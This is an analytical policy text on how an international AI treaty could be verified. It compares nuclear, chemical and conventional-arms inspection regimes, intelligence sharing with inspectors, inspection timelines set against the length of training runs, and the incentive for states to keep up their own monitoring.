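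The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 links national monitoring to international inspection more explicitly than any of the other agreements. Its text is available as a schedule to Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998).

An international network does the everyday monitoring. Its 337 facilities detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. The host countries own and operate the stations, but the treaty organisation supervises the network and pays for much of it. Every member may see all the data, raw and processed, so a small country with no satellites can examine the same measurements as a great power.

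Members may also use their own national means. *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American government's commentary on the treaty, describes a long argument in which some states objected that countries with better instruments would use them selectively. These states wanted to exclude national data as grounds for an inspection, but the United States refused. Under paragraph 37, a request for inspection can be based on data from the international network, national technical means or both. The objecting states gained a reference to respect for state sovereignty, which the commentary says adds nothing to existing law.

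National data can start an inspection but cannot force one:

1. A state sends its evidence to the treaty's Executive Council, with the estimated time and place of the suspected explosion.
2. Within six hours, the treaty organisation passes the request to the suspected state, which then has up to 72 hours to explain itself.
3. The council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.
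4. If they do, inspectors reach the country within six days of the original request.
5. After 25 days the inspectors report on their progress, and they continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

States can also offer data from stations outside the network. If a state wants official status for such a station, the organisation certifies the equipment and arranges to authenticate its data. This gives other members some protection against false readings, which they would not have if a government just handed over a file.

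The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and eight of them had not ratified it when Baker wrote in 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The treaty's sensor network operates anyway, and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. But countries have no right to an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, so nobody knows whether satellite images from one country would persuade 30 governments to approve an inspection.

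Much of this design would suit an AI agreement, especially the equal access to data and the rule that national evidence can support a request. The sensors would be harder to copy. A host cannot stop the waves from a large explosion from crossing its borders, but a training run gives off no signal that stations in other countries could pick up. An AI network would probably need instruments in data centres or access to electricity records, and the host could switch off the instruments or withhold the records.

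The timetable would also be too slow. In the six days between the request and the inspectors' arrival, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for two training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The operator could also erase a server's records in that time, whereas an underground explosion leaves radioactive traces. Inspectors would have to arrive much sooner or rely on logs that the operator could not alter.

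### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it to check the declarations. The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

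The central calculation is a balance, much like a stocktake in a shop:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520. If inspectors measure 517, they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the three-kilogram gap.

This works only for material that inspectors know about. In 1946 an American government report warned that inspection alone would not be an adequate safeguard if countries could otherwise develop nuclear energy as they liked. Iraq later accepted regular inspections of its declared material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while running a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings close to the ones that inspectors visited. The programme's scale became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. National monitoring by Western intelligence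 agencies had also missed much of it.

Iraq's good record with inspectors may have helped it cheat. UNIDIR warns that a cheating state can use verification to claim a "clean bill of health". An AI developer could do the same by opening one data centre to every possible check while training a forbidden model in another. Baker says the old safeguards system repeatedly failed to find undeclared nuclear facilities, though the weapons programmes behind them were abandoned or discovered by others before they produced a weapon.

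The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, largely in response to Iraq's undeclared nuclear program. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, including some at sites with no nuclear material, and give inspectors wider access at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. Baker reports that inspectors investigate suspicious sites much more often under the protocol because these investigations are politically easier to start.

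*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts now also compare what a state declares and what inspectors measure with a third body of information, which includes open sources and whatever governments choose to share about other countries. Software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results. Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, she considers this the easiest to copy for AI, because it needs nobody's consent. Epoch AI's public database of data centres already provides some of the information needed.

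National monitoring has an informal role in nuclear safeguards. States may pass on tips from their intelligence agencies, but they are not required to.

Baker finds no known major failure in countries where the IAEA applies both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but a government planning a secret programme can refuse to sign the protocol, so the countries that accept it may be the least likely to cheat.

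Accounting for AI chips would be fairly similar to accounting for uranium, because inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and compare the totals with sales records. But unlike a theft of plutonium, which leaves a gap in the accounts, a forbidden training run would not show up in them, because the chips never have to leave their racks.

Inspectors of AI training runs would also have less time. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of plutonium that is ready for weapons use. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days.

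The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and they have opened only facilities that they chose to offer. These five include the United States and China, the countries that an AI agreement would most need to cover. The IAEA has mostly inspected states without nuclear weapons, so its record provides little evidence of how the two strongest AI powers would treat inspectors.

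### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent in this respect. The United States, Russia and China are all members and accept international inspectors under the same treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors. Its inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons and still routinely visit civilian chemical plants, including privately owned ones. National authorities collect declarations from companies and pass them to the Organisation. An AI inspectorate would also deal mainly with competing private companies that have trade secrets.

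Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected state cannot refuse, though it can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The convention has no clause on national technical means, but the requesting state must explain its concern and may base that explanation on its own intelligence.

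The voting rule is much more favourable to inspection than the one in the test-ban treaty. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so a suspected state needs 31 votes to stop an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of its council's 51 members could stop one by voting against it or abstaining.

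Even so, no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Syria, which was an ally of Russia, fits this explanation. It joined the convention in 2013, and when reports of chemical attacks continued, the organisation sent a fact-finding mission rather than a challenge inspection.

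But a patron's protection cannot explain why states have not used the right against anyone else in nearly thirty years. They have other reasons to hesitate. A government may have to reveal some of its intelligence to make a convincing case. The accused state might demand an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent, even if it had only moved the evidence. All three reasons would apply to AI, perhaps more strongly, because an operator can delete data faster than anyone can clean a chemical plant.

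The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some violations, but there is no good way to measure this. An AI treaty could also give states the right to request challenge inspections, and they might never use it.

Inspectors of AI training would also look for different things than chemical weapons inspectors do. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, while the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical sample can therefore establish a weapons purpose, but a chip count can't show what the chips are used for. A compute threshold would reduce this problem because it would apply to a training run regardless of its purpose.

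### What a database of treaties shows

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. The parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of bilateral cases. International organisations provided the inspectors in 4.9 per cent of bilateral cases and 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. They also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

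The researchers see strong historical support here for an international inspectorate in a multilateral AI treaty, but the numbers are a little less clear. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, the only split that fits the percentages would be 61 bilateral mechanisms, three with international inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 with international inspectors. Slightly more than half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties would therefore have had no international inspectors.

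The analysis counts mechanisms rather than treaties, so a few complicated agreements could strongly affect the result. It also came out of a two-day research event, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the paper introducing the database as still under review.

At least two multilateral treaties already have clauses that protect national means of verification, which makes another of the researchers' findings more doubtful. They report that all ten non-interference clauses in the data, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties, and they conclude that protecting national means in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

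Article IV, paragraph 6, of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids members to interfere with one another's national technical means of verification. According to the American commentary, this means that a state may not destroy, blind or jam them.

The other is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, aircraft and other weapons. Article XV of the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993) forbids both interference and concealment. The table compares the two with the ABM Treaty.

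| | ABM Treaty (1972) | CFE Treaty (1990) | Test-ban treaty (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | 22 at signature | Open to all states |
| Protected means | National | National or multinational | National, as well as the treaty's own verification system |
| Ban on interference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate ban on concealment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main exception | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | Normal cover during training, maintenance and operations | Protection of sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty |

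The database may leave these treaties out or classify them differently. The CFE Treaty was in some ways an agreement between two blocs, and the test-ban treaty is not in force. But the finding is wrong as a claim about treaty texts, and the drafters of an AI treaty would have multilateral wording to copy.

The CFE Treaty also shows that many states can inspect one another without an international inspectorate. Members sent their own teams to declared sites and could make challenge inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes these inspections as working together with national technical means and information exchanges.

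Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, each state had to accept only a certain number of inspections in a given period, so its allies could have used up that quota with friendly inspections. Article XIV therefore forbids states to inspect members of their own group in order to defeat the purpose of verification. An AI treaty with inspection quotas would need a similar rule.

An AI treaty could borrow the CFE Treaty's protection of "multinational" means, so that several smaller countries could share satellites and analysts without interference from the other parties. But a non-interference clause protects satellites only while the treaty lasts. Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023, and Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the ABM Treaty ended after the United States left it in June 2002.

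All three treaties protect only technical means that a state uses in keeping with international law, and the test-ban treaty specifically mentions respect for sovereignty. Satellites clearly qualify. An informant inside a laboratory is not a technical means, and breaking into a foreign company's computers would probably violate international law. A clause copied from these treaties would therefore protect the instruments that can find a data centre, but not some of the methods most likely to reveal what its chips are computing.

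## Giving intelligence to inspectors, and judging compliance

National intelligence agencies are better than international inspectors at finding the first signs of secret activity, according to *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014). Inspectors can then enter a site to confirm or refute the suspicion, because other states see international bodies as legitimate. This only works if the agencies share what they know. Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, says arms control agreements generally permit such sharing but that it is controversial.

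### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose State A's intelligence agency learns that State B is training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Several things usually have to happen before an inspector sees the chips:

1. The agency decides whether to tell the inspectorate at all.
2. It removes details that would show how it found out, and hands over the rest.
3. The inspectorate's analysts compare the tip with other information, such as B's declarations and commercial satellite images.
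4. They ask B to explain, or request access to the site.
5. A governing council may have to approve the visit.
6. Inspectors go in and report what they find.

Many tips probably never reach inspectors, because states face what Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call a "disclosure dilemma". A state gains politically by exposing a violator, but if the evidence circulates widely, the violator can work out where it came from. Engineers who learn that someone has read their messages will change how they communicate, and an informant may go to prison or be killed. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help organise international pressure, but they kept the information to themselves.

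Removing the sensitive details from a tip often makes it less convincing, because the recipients can't check it and know that the sender has an interest in the outcome. Showing the full evidence only to close allies doesn't solve this. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, Carnegie and Carson write that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

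The proposed solution is an international body that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it, and publishes only its conclusions. It needs secure storage, a short list of staff with access, penalties for leaks, and a reputation for neutrality.

The vault does not have to be perfect. In simplified form, a state will share its evidence if:

political benefit > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

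Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state puts the benefit of sharing intelligence at 10 and the loss of its source at 40. Publication would almost certainly expose the source, so the state stays silent. If a confidential channel lowers the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 8 and the state shares. It would still not share intelligence supplied by an informant whose loss it put at 100, because the expected loss would be 20.

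Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that leaks from such bodies are rare. But one official told them that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He still thought the protection was worthwhile because it kept most states out. The protection would be much less useful for a tip about a government that can get in, and those governments are likely to include the states with the largest AI data centres.

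Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory on nuclear weapons by collecting new data on intelligence that states had given to the IAEA and examining every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result supports the theory quite directly. The second is harder to interpret, because inspectors also gained wider access in the same period, and a fall in suspected facilities could partly reflect better concealment.

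A tip can also be wrong, or a government may invent it. An inspection based on a false lead uses staff time and perhaps part of a quota, exposes an innocent state's secrets, and makes the next request harder to justify.

Biased selection is a harder problem because every tip may be accurate. Governments choose what to pass on, and they have little reason to report an ally. An inspectorate that honestly follows up every good lead could therefore spend most of its time investigating the rivals of the states with the best satellites. Carnegie and Carson accept that their solution gives well-informed states subtle influence.

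States may even keep quiet about a rival's violations. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken an agreement by showing how common cheating is and by making other states feel more threatened. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. A government that discovered a forbidden training run might keep it secret if it feared that other countries would respond with runs of their own.

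### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a 150-page declaration of its nuclear material and equipment. According to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018), North Korea declared that it had extracted 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in 1990, an extraction that American intelligence had missed. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more than once. In this case the inspectors found the first evidence of a discrepancy, the reverse of Acton's usual pattern.

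In February 1993 the IAEA showed its Board of Governors American satellite images of two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste. Board members without satellites could then see the evidence, and the Board called on North Korea to admit inspectors to the sites. North Korea objected that the agency was using an enemy's intelligence, refused the inspection and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Washington Institute recounts.

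The images were persuasive enough to win a vote but did not get inspectors into the sites. Uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had extracted before 1991 later complicated its 1994 nuclear deal with the United States. 38 North warns that Washington tends to treat its intelligence estimates as facts. The same could easily happen with AI, where estimates of China's total computing capacity range from 2.7 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

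### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies, so it depended on governments for intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Because Iraq was moving evidence to hide it from inspectors, UNSCOM also began listening to Iraqi communications.

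In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq for its own purposes, which gave Iraq good evidence for an accusation it had long made. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let any back for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, so espionage was not the only cause of this gap. But the reports badly damaged UNSCOM's reputation, and the UN replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments.

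Those inspectors and the IAEA returned in November 2002. The United States claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying them. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

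The United States invaded later that month. An American-led team then searched the country and found no stockpiles either, so the inspectors had been right on the main points. But they could not have proved that nothing was hidden anywhere in Iraq, and the American government would not accept the remaining doubt. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would face the same difficulty, because they could search 50 buildings and still not know whether a run was hidden in another.

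### Iran and Syria

The IAEA's long investigation of Iran relied heavily on information from other governments. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how the agency had moved since 1991 from checking declared sites towards looking for secret ones, which required more outside information. Governments sometimes degraded satellite images before sharing them, which made them harder to authenticate. Russia complained that the agency's work had become "intelligence-driven", and asked how it could be sure that bad information would not provide cover for American interference. Iran's ambassador said that Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter the national security domain of developing countries.

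A leak in 2012 strengthened these complaints. Officials of a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of nuclear explosive yield, and the AP published it. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably seen the document already and was debating whether it was genuine. Publication turned that technical debate into a political one.

Hibbs concludes that in a crisis the IAEA's credibility depends on its director general. ElBaradei rejected the intelligence on Iraq in 2003, and his successor, Yukiya Amano, accepted the intelligence on Iran in 2011. ElBaradei's rejection probably made Amano's acceptance more persuasive. The head of an AI inspectorate would need similar independence and might have only days to decide whether to accept a government's intelligence.

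Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if inspectors asked to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two sides had to settle the dispute within 24 days. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, argue that this was fast enough to catch most nuclear work, because traces of uranium would remain. Iran might have been able to remove a few clean centrifuges, but intelligence agencies could have noticed the rush to move them. Hibbs and Persbo also expected that some undeclared violations would escape detection without reliable intelligence. The IAEA therefore needed national agencies both to find undeclared sites and to watch them during disputes over access.

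For AI, 24 days would be far too long, since even the test-ban treaty's six days would give an operator time to finish a run and erase the records.

Governments with good intelligence may decide not to involve inspectors until it is too late. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA its evidence only the following April. By the time inspectors arrived, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. The Israeli operation is therefore a strange example of intelligence agencies supporting the IAEA, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists it as one. A state that found a secret training run might also prefer to sabotage it before involving inspectors.

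### Who decides

An international body can rule on whether a state has complied, or supply evidence and let governments judge. The IAEA is closer to the first model. Its director general reports what inspectors have found, and the Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its obligations. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The test-ban treaty's organisation is closer to the second model. It gives every member its sensor data, and the members judge for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion.

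A compliance ruling by the inspectorate gives states a common basis for sanctions and helps governments that lack the experts to interpret the evidence. But a suspected state and its allies could try to block the ruling, and a mistaken ruling would harm the inspectorate more than one government's mistaken estimate would. An inspectorate that only supplies data is harder to obstruct, but the United States and China could announce opposite conclusions from the same chip records, and most other countries would have to choose which of them to believe.

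The voting rule can matter as much as the evidence. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, five of the eight members of a joint commission could settle a dispute over access. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, so Russia, China and Iran could not stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, instead requires a challenge inspection to have the consensus of an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, however strong the evidence.

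A Carnegie Endowment (2010) commentary discusses a proposal to have the International Court of Justice rule on nuclear compliance instead of the Security Council. No state has a veto at the court, but according to the commentary, it probably would not be quick or effective enough. The commentary also argues that enforcement matters more than verification, because verification can never be perfect.

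States will also consider what a ruling might lead to. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had clearly prepared the attack before the vote, but other governments may still worry that an inspectorate's ruling could help to justify force against them. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a state to sabotage or attack a facility if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans. The council would review the action, but in an emergency that might happen only afterwards, so a false lead could start a war.

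### How much doubt is acceptable

Inspectors can report that they would probably have detected a violation, but someone still has to decide whether that probability is high enough. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, has worked on this question since her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). As Daley summarises her argument, whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement about how much risk to accept, which the quality of monitoring cannot settle by itself.

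The debate over a nuclear test ban is a good example. A country can weaken the vibrations that distant instruments record from an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice. It depended on the local rock, how secretly a country could dig the cavity, and whether radioactive gas would escape. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

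An analysis in AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, gives some broader support. It scored treaties by how intensively they verify compliance. Treaties on high-risk subjects averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from aircraft, scored 36.5. The analysis attributes the exceptions mainly to politics. The scores involve judgement, so they are only rough evidence.

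The main objection to Gallagher's argument is that politics cannot change what an instrument detects. Daley accepts this. Detection limits, false alarm rates and the costs of evasion all limit which standards a government can reasonably call adequate. For example, even in the best case that Kimpson and colleagues measured, power readings at a large site could miss a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, though they would be unlikely to miss one of 10^27. A government could reasonably accept this under the higher threshold, but under the lower one it would need another way to detect the run or have to accept the risk of missing it.

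In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined verification as effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit of the violation, as New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. James Baker, then Secretary of State, later added that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations.

Nitze's test is useful for AI because it takes time into account. A missile programme needs years of testing and production before it changes the military balance, whereas a model may be useful on the day its training ends, and its owner can copy it to other sites within hours. Daley argues that a system that detects a run only after the developer has copied the model provides information but no warning. Applying the test can still be political, because governments may disagree about which training runs are militarily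 significant.

Secrecy makes it easier for both supporters and opponents of arms control to exaggerate. *Politics of verification*, written during the Cold War, describes supporters who claimed that American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents who produced long lists of alleged violations. The public could not check either because almost all the evidence was secret. If an inspectorate published its detection rates and error margins, such exaggerations would be easier to challenge, but cheats would also learn how much they could do without being caught.

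### Evidence of a secret training run

The evidence that governments can most easily share about an undeclared training run is also the evidence that says least about it.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main difficulty in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite image | A building with heavy cooling and a large power supply | Few, since anyone can buy one |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | A foreign utility usually holds them |
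| Chip sales records | Chips missing from the declared total | They contain commercial secrets |
| Spy satellite image | Finer detail, perhaps including heat | It reveals what the satellite can do |
| Intercepted message | That training is under way, and perhaps its size | The developer may change its communications |
| Informant's account | The purpose, location and people involved | The informant may be in danger |

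Scher and colleagues consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence. They suggest, for instance, that inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. They propose that inspectors see only limited samples of sales records. Electricity records would miss a site with its own generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130, so a government might be able to power a large hidden site without using the grid.

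Before a visit, inspectors need only good enough grounds to choose the site, not proof of a training run. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public information to be most useful in combination with inspections of suspicious sites. An agency that learned of a hidden data centre from an informant could protect the informant by buying a commercial image of the building and giving that to the inspectorate. But the image alone might look unconvincing, and if the council rejected the request for an inspection, the agency would have to choose between revealing more and giving up.

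MIRI's draft has a more serious problem. It asks states to give intelligence to a central technical body, and promises to protect confidential information and whistleblowers' identities. That promise is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese data centre would therefore go to the Chinese government. Japan or India would presumably hesitate to report anything about the United States or China. Carnegie and Carson's theory implies that states would keep their best evidence to themselves. A treaty could avoid this by giving both powers all the inspection data but keeping state-supplied intelligence separate.

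Speed is the other difficulty. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose, with mostly invented times, that:

- State A's agency takes 10 days to notice the run and check its evidence.
- Officials take 5 days to decide what they can share.
- The inspectorate takes 3 days to assess the tip.
- The suspected state has 5 days to explain itself, as MIRI's draft allows.
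- The council votes within 2 days.
- The state then has 24 hours to open the site, also as in the draft.

Inspectors would arrive on day 26, three days before the run finished. If the site had 20,000 H100-equivalents, the run would end after about 14 days, before the inspectorate received the tip.

MIRI's draft sets a deadline for access but none for the council's vote, which could be the slowest step. States could save time elsewhere by agreeing in advance on what a tip must contain and by keeping intelligence officers in permanent contact with the inspectorate. The inspectorate could also skip the request for an explanation when it had strong evidence, or require the suspected state to preserve its records immediately. The draft lets officials watch a suspected site during the final 24 hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would stop someone from carrying out chips or disks,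 but someone could still send a finished model out over a network cable.

### Findings for states without satellites

A state with no satellites or large intelligence service usually hears about a violation from a government that wants action. An inspectorate could tell it whether the accusation is true. In early 2003, the members of the Security Council included Chile, Mexico, Cameroon and Angola, none of which could check the American claims about Iraq on its own. The inspectors' reports gave them an independent account to judge those claims against. The United States and Britain withdrew a resolution that would have cleared the way for war because they could not gather enough votes, but the smaller states could not stop them from invading anyway.

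Such a state would also need to know what the finding covers. Inspectors might say that they found no forbidden training run at one data centre, which is much weaker than saying there was none in the whole country. The IAEA makes a similar distinction. It can confirm that a country's declared material is accounted for, and in some cases it also concludes that there is no sign of undeclared material. As of 2015, it had drawn this "broader conclusion" for 65 of the 126 countries with an Additional Protocol in force, and it reviewed each conclusion every year. Hibbs and Persbo stress that a country without the broader conclusion has not necessarily done anything wrong.

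An AI inspectorate would find it harder to justify a conclusion about a whole country, because small data centres are numerous and difficult to find. It would rely partly on tips from a few well-equipped governments, so a country that none of them wanted to embarrass might get a clean report because nobody had told inspectors where to look. The inspectorate could help smaller states judge this risk by publishing how many sites it chose itself and how many it visited because of a government's tip, without naming the government.

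## Whether inspection weakens the incentive to keep national capacity

International inspectors would depend on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look for secret data centres. If governments cut those agencies' work on AI because inspectors were already visiting data centres, the inspectors would lose their best leads. Governments' reason to cut depends largely on where violations happen. Extra national monitoring adds little at sites that inspectors already visit, but it may be worth more than before at hidden sites, because a suspicion can now lead to a search.

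### A declared site and an undeclared one

The probabilities in these two examples are invented.

Suppose a state's own instruments would detect a violation at a declared data centre with probability 0.6, and inspectors would independently detect it with probability 0.9. Both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so at least one detects it with probability 0.96. If the state hires more analysts and raises its own probability of detection to 0.7, the combined probability rises by only 0.01, to 0.97, compared with a gain of 0.10 if there were no inspectors.

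Inspectors have no role at an undeclared data centre until someone suspects it. Suppose national monitoring has a 60% chance of raising suspicion about a violation there, and the state can prove the violation to other governments in 20% of those cases. The overall chance of proof is then 12%. If inspectors sent to the site could prove the violation in 80% of cases, the overall chance would rise to 48%. Improving national monitoring so that the chance of suspicion rises from 60% to 70% would add 8 percentage points to the chance of proof with inspectors, compared with 2 without them.

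| | Result without inspection | Result with inspection | Gain from raising 0.6 to 0.7, without inspection | Same gain, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site (detection) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Undeclared site (proof) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Better inspectors therefore make national effort less valuable at declared sites and more valuable at undeclared ones, which could change what a government is willing to pay for. If catching a violator is worth 100 to the state and the extra analysts cost 5, it would hire them to watch declared sites only if there were no inspectors, because the gain would be 10 without inspectors and 1 with them. It would hire them to search for undeclared sites only if there were inspectors, because that gain would be 2 without inspectors and 8 with them.

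A government that doesn't know where a rival might cheat has to consider declared and undeclared sites together. If the same analysts improve monitoring of both, and the government values detection and proof equally, inspection raises the return on their work when more than 60 per cent of violations would take place at undeclared sites. Inspection probably raises that share, because a government that wants to cheat has more reason to do it where inspectors don't go.

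Cutting national monitoring of declared sites does little harm by itself. Even if it stopped, inspectors would still detect 90 per cent of violations there, more than the state could alone. But the people who estimate the capacity of a known data centre are probably also the ones who would recognise a hidden one. If a government dismissed them and its chance of suspecting a secret site fell below 0.15, the chance of proof would fall below the original 0.12, even with inspectors.

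The gain at undeclared sites also depends on whether inspectors go there. If a governing council approved only half of the requests, the extra analysts would add 0.05 instead of 0.08. If it approved none, they would add 0.02, as they did before the treaty. Apparently no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a right that went similarly unused would give a finance ministry little reason to fund more analysts.

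Inspection may also change which skills a government needs. Finding suspicious sites becomes more valuable, but a state has less need to gather enough evidence to convince other governments, because inspectors can do that. It might sensibly move money from collecting proof to searching for sites. It could then lose the ability to make a public case without the inspectorate, even if its total budget stayed the same.

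### Free-riding

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) provides the economic argument that national capacity will decline. It treats an alliance's defence as a collective good, meaning that members who don't pay still benefit, or that protecting one more member costs little. Each state spends until another unit of defence costs more than it is worth to that state, and ignores what the unit is worth to its allies.

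Suppose a satellite programme to monitor AI sites would cost $50 million a year and be worth $30 million a year to each of ten states that saw the results. It would be worth $300 million in total, but no state would buy it alone. If one of the ten were larger and valued it at $60 million, that state would buy it and the other nine could pay nothing. Alliances therefore tend to produce too little of collective goods and leave their largest members with more than their share of the cost.

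NATO's figures for 1964 fit this theory fairly well. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, a moderate correlation in a small sample. The theory also has critics. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) argues that more than twenty years later, it was still very unclear what it meant to call America's allies free riders.

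An inspectorate's findings are close to a pure collective good if every member receives them, because one more government can read a report on a data centre at almost no extra cost. The theory of collective goods predicts that France or Japan would cut its own monitoring of AI sites before the United States or China did, though many smaller states have almost no monitoring to cut.

Even fewer governments might then do their own monitoring. The inspectorate would get its tips from two or three of them, so their choice of which violations to report would matter more. It might also be short of money, since Olson and Zeckhauser note that many countries, especially small ones, had failed to pay their quotas to the United Nations.

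Their theory allows for one important exception. When a country feels extremely insecure, it may not cut its own defence at all as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew rapidly. A government that thought a rival's secret training run could give it a lasting military lead might behave the same way.

### Slackening when others also watch

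People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that hiring more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because of "social shirking", in which each guard relies on the others. An intelligence analyst who knows that inspectors visit a data centre every month might study the latest image of it less closely.

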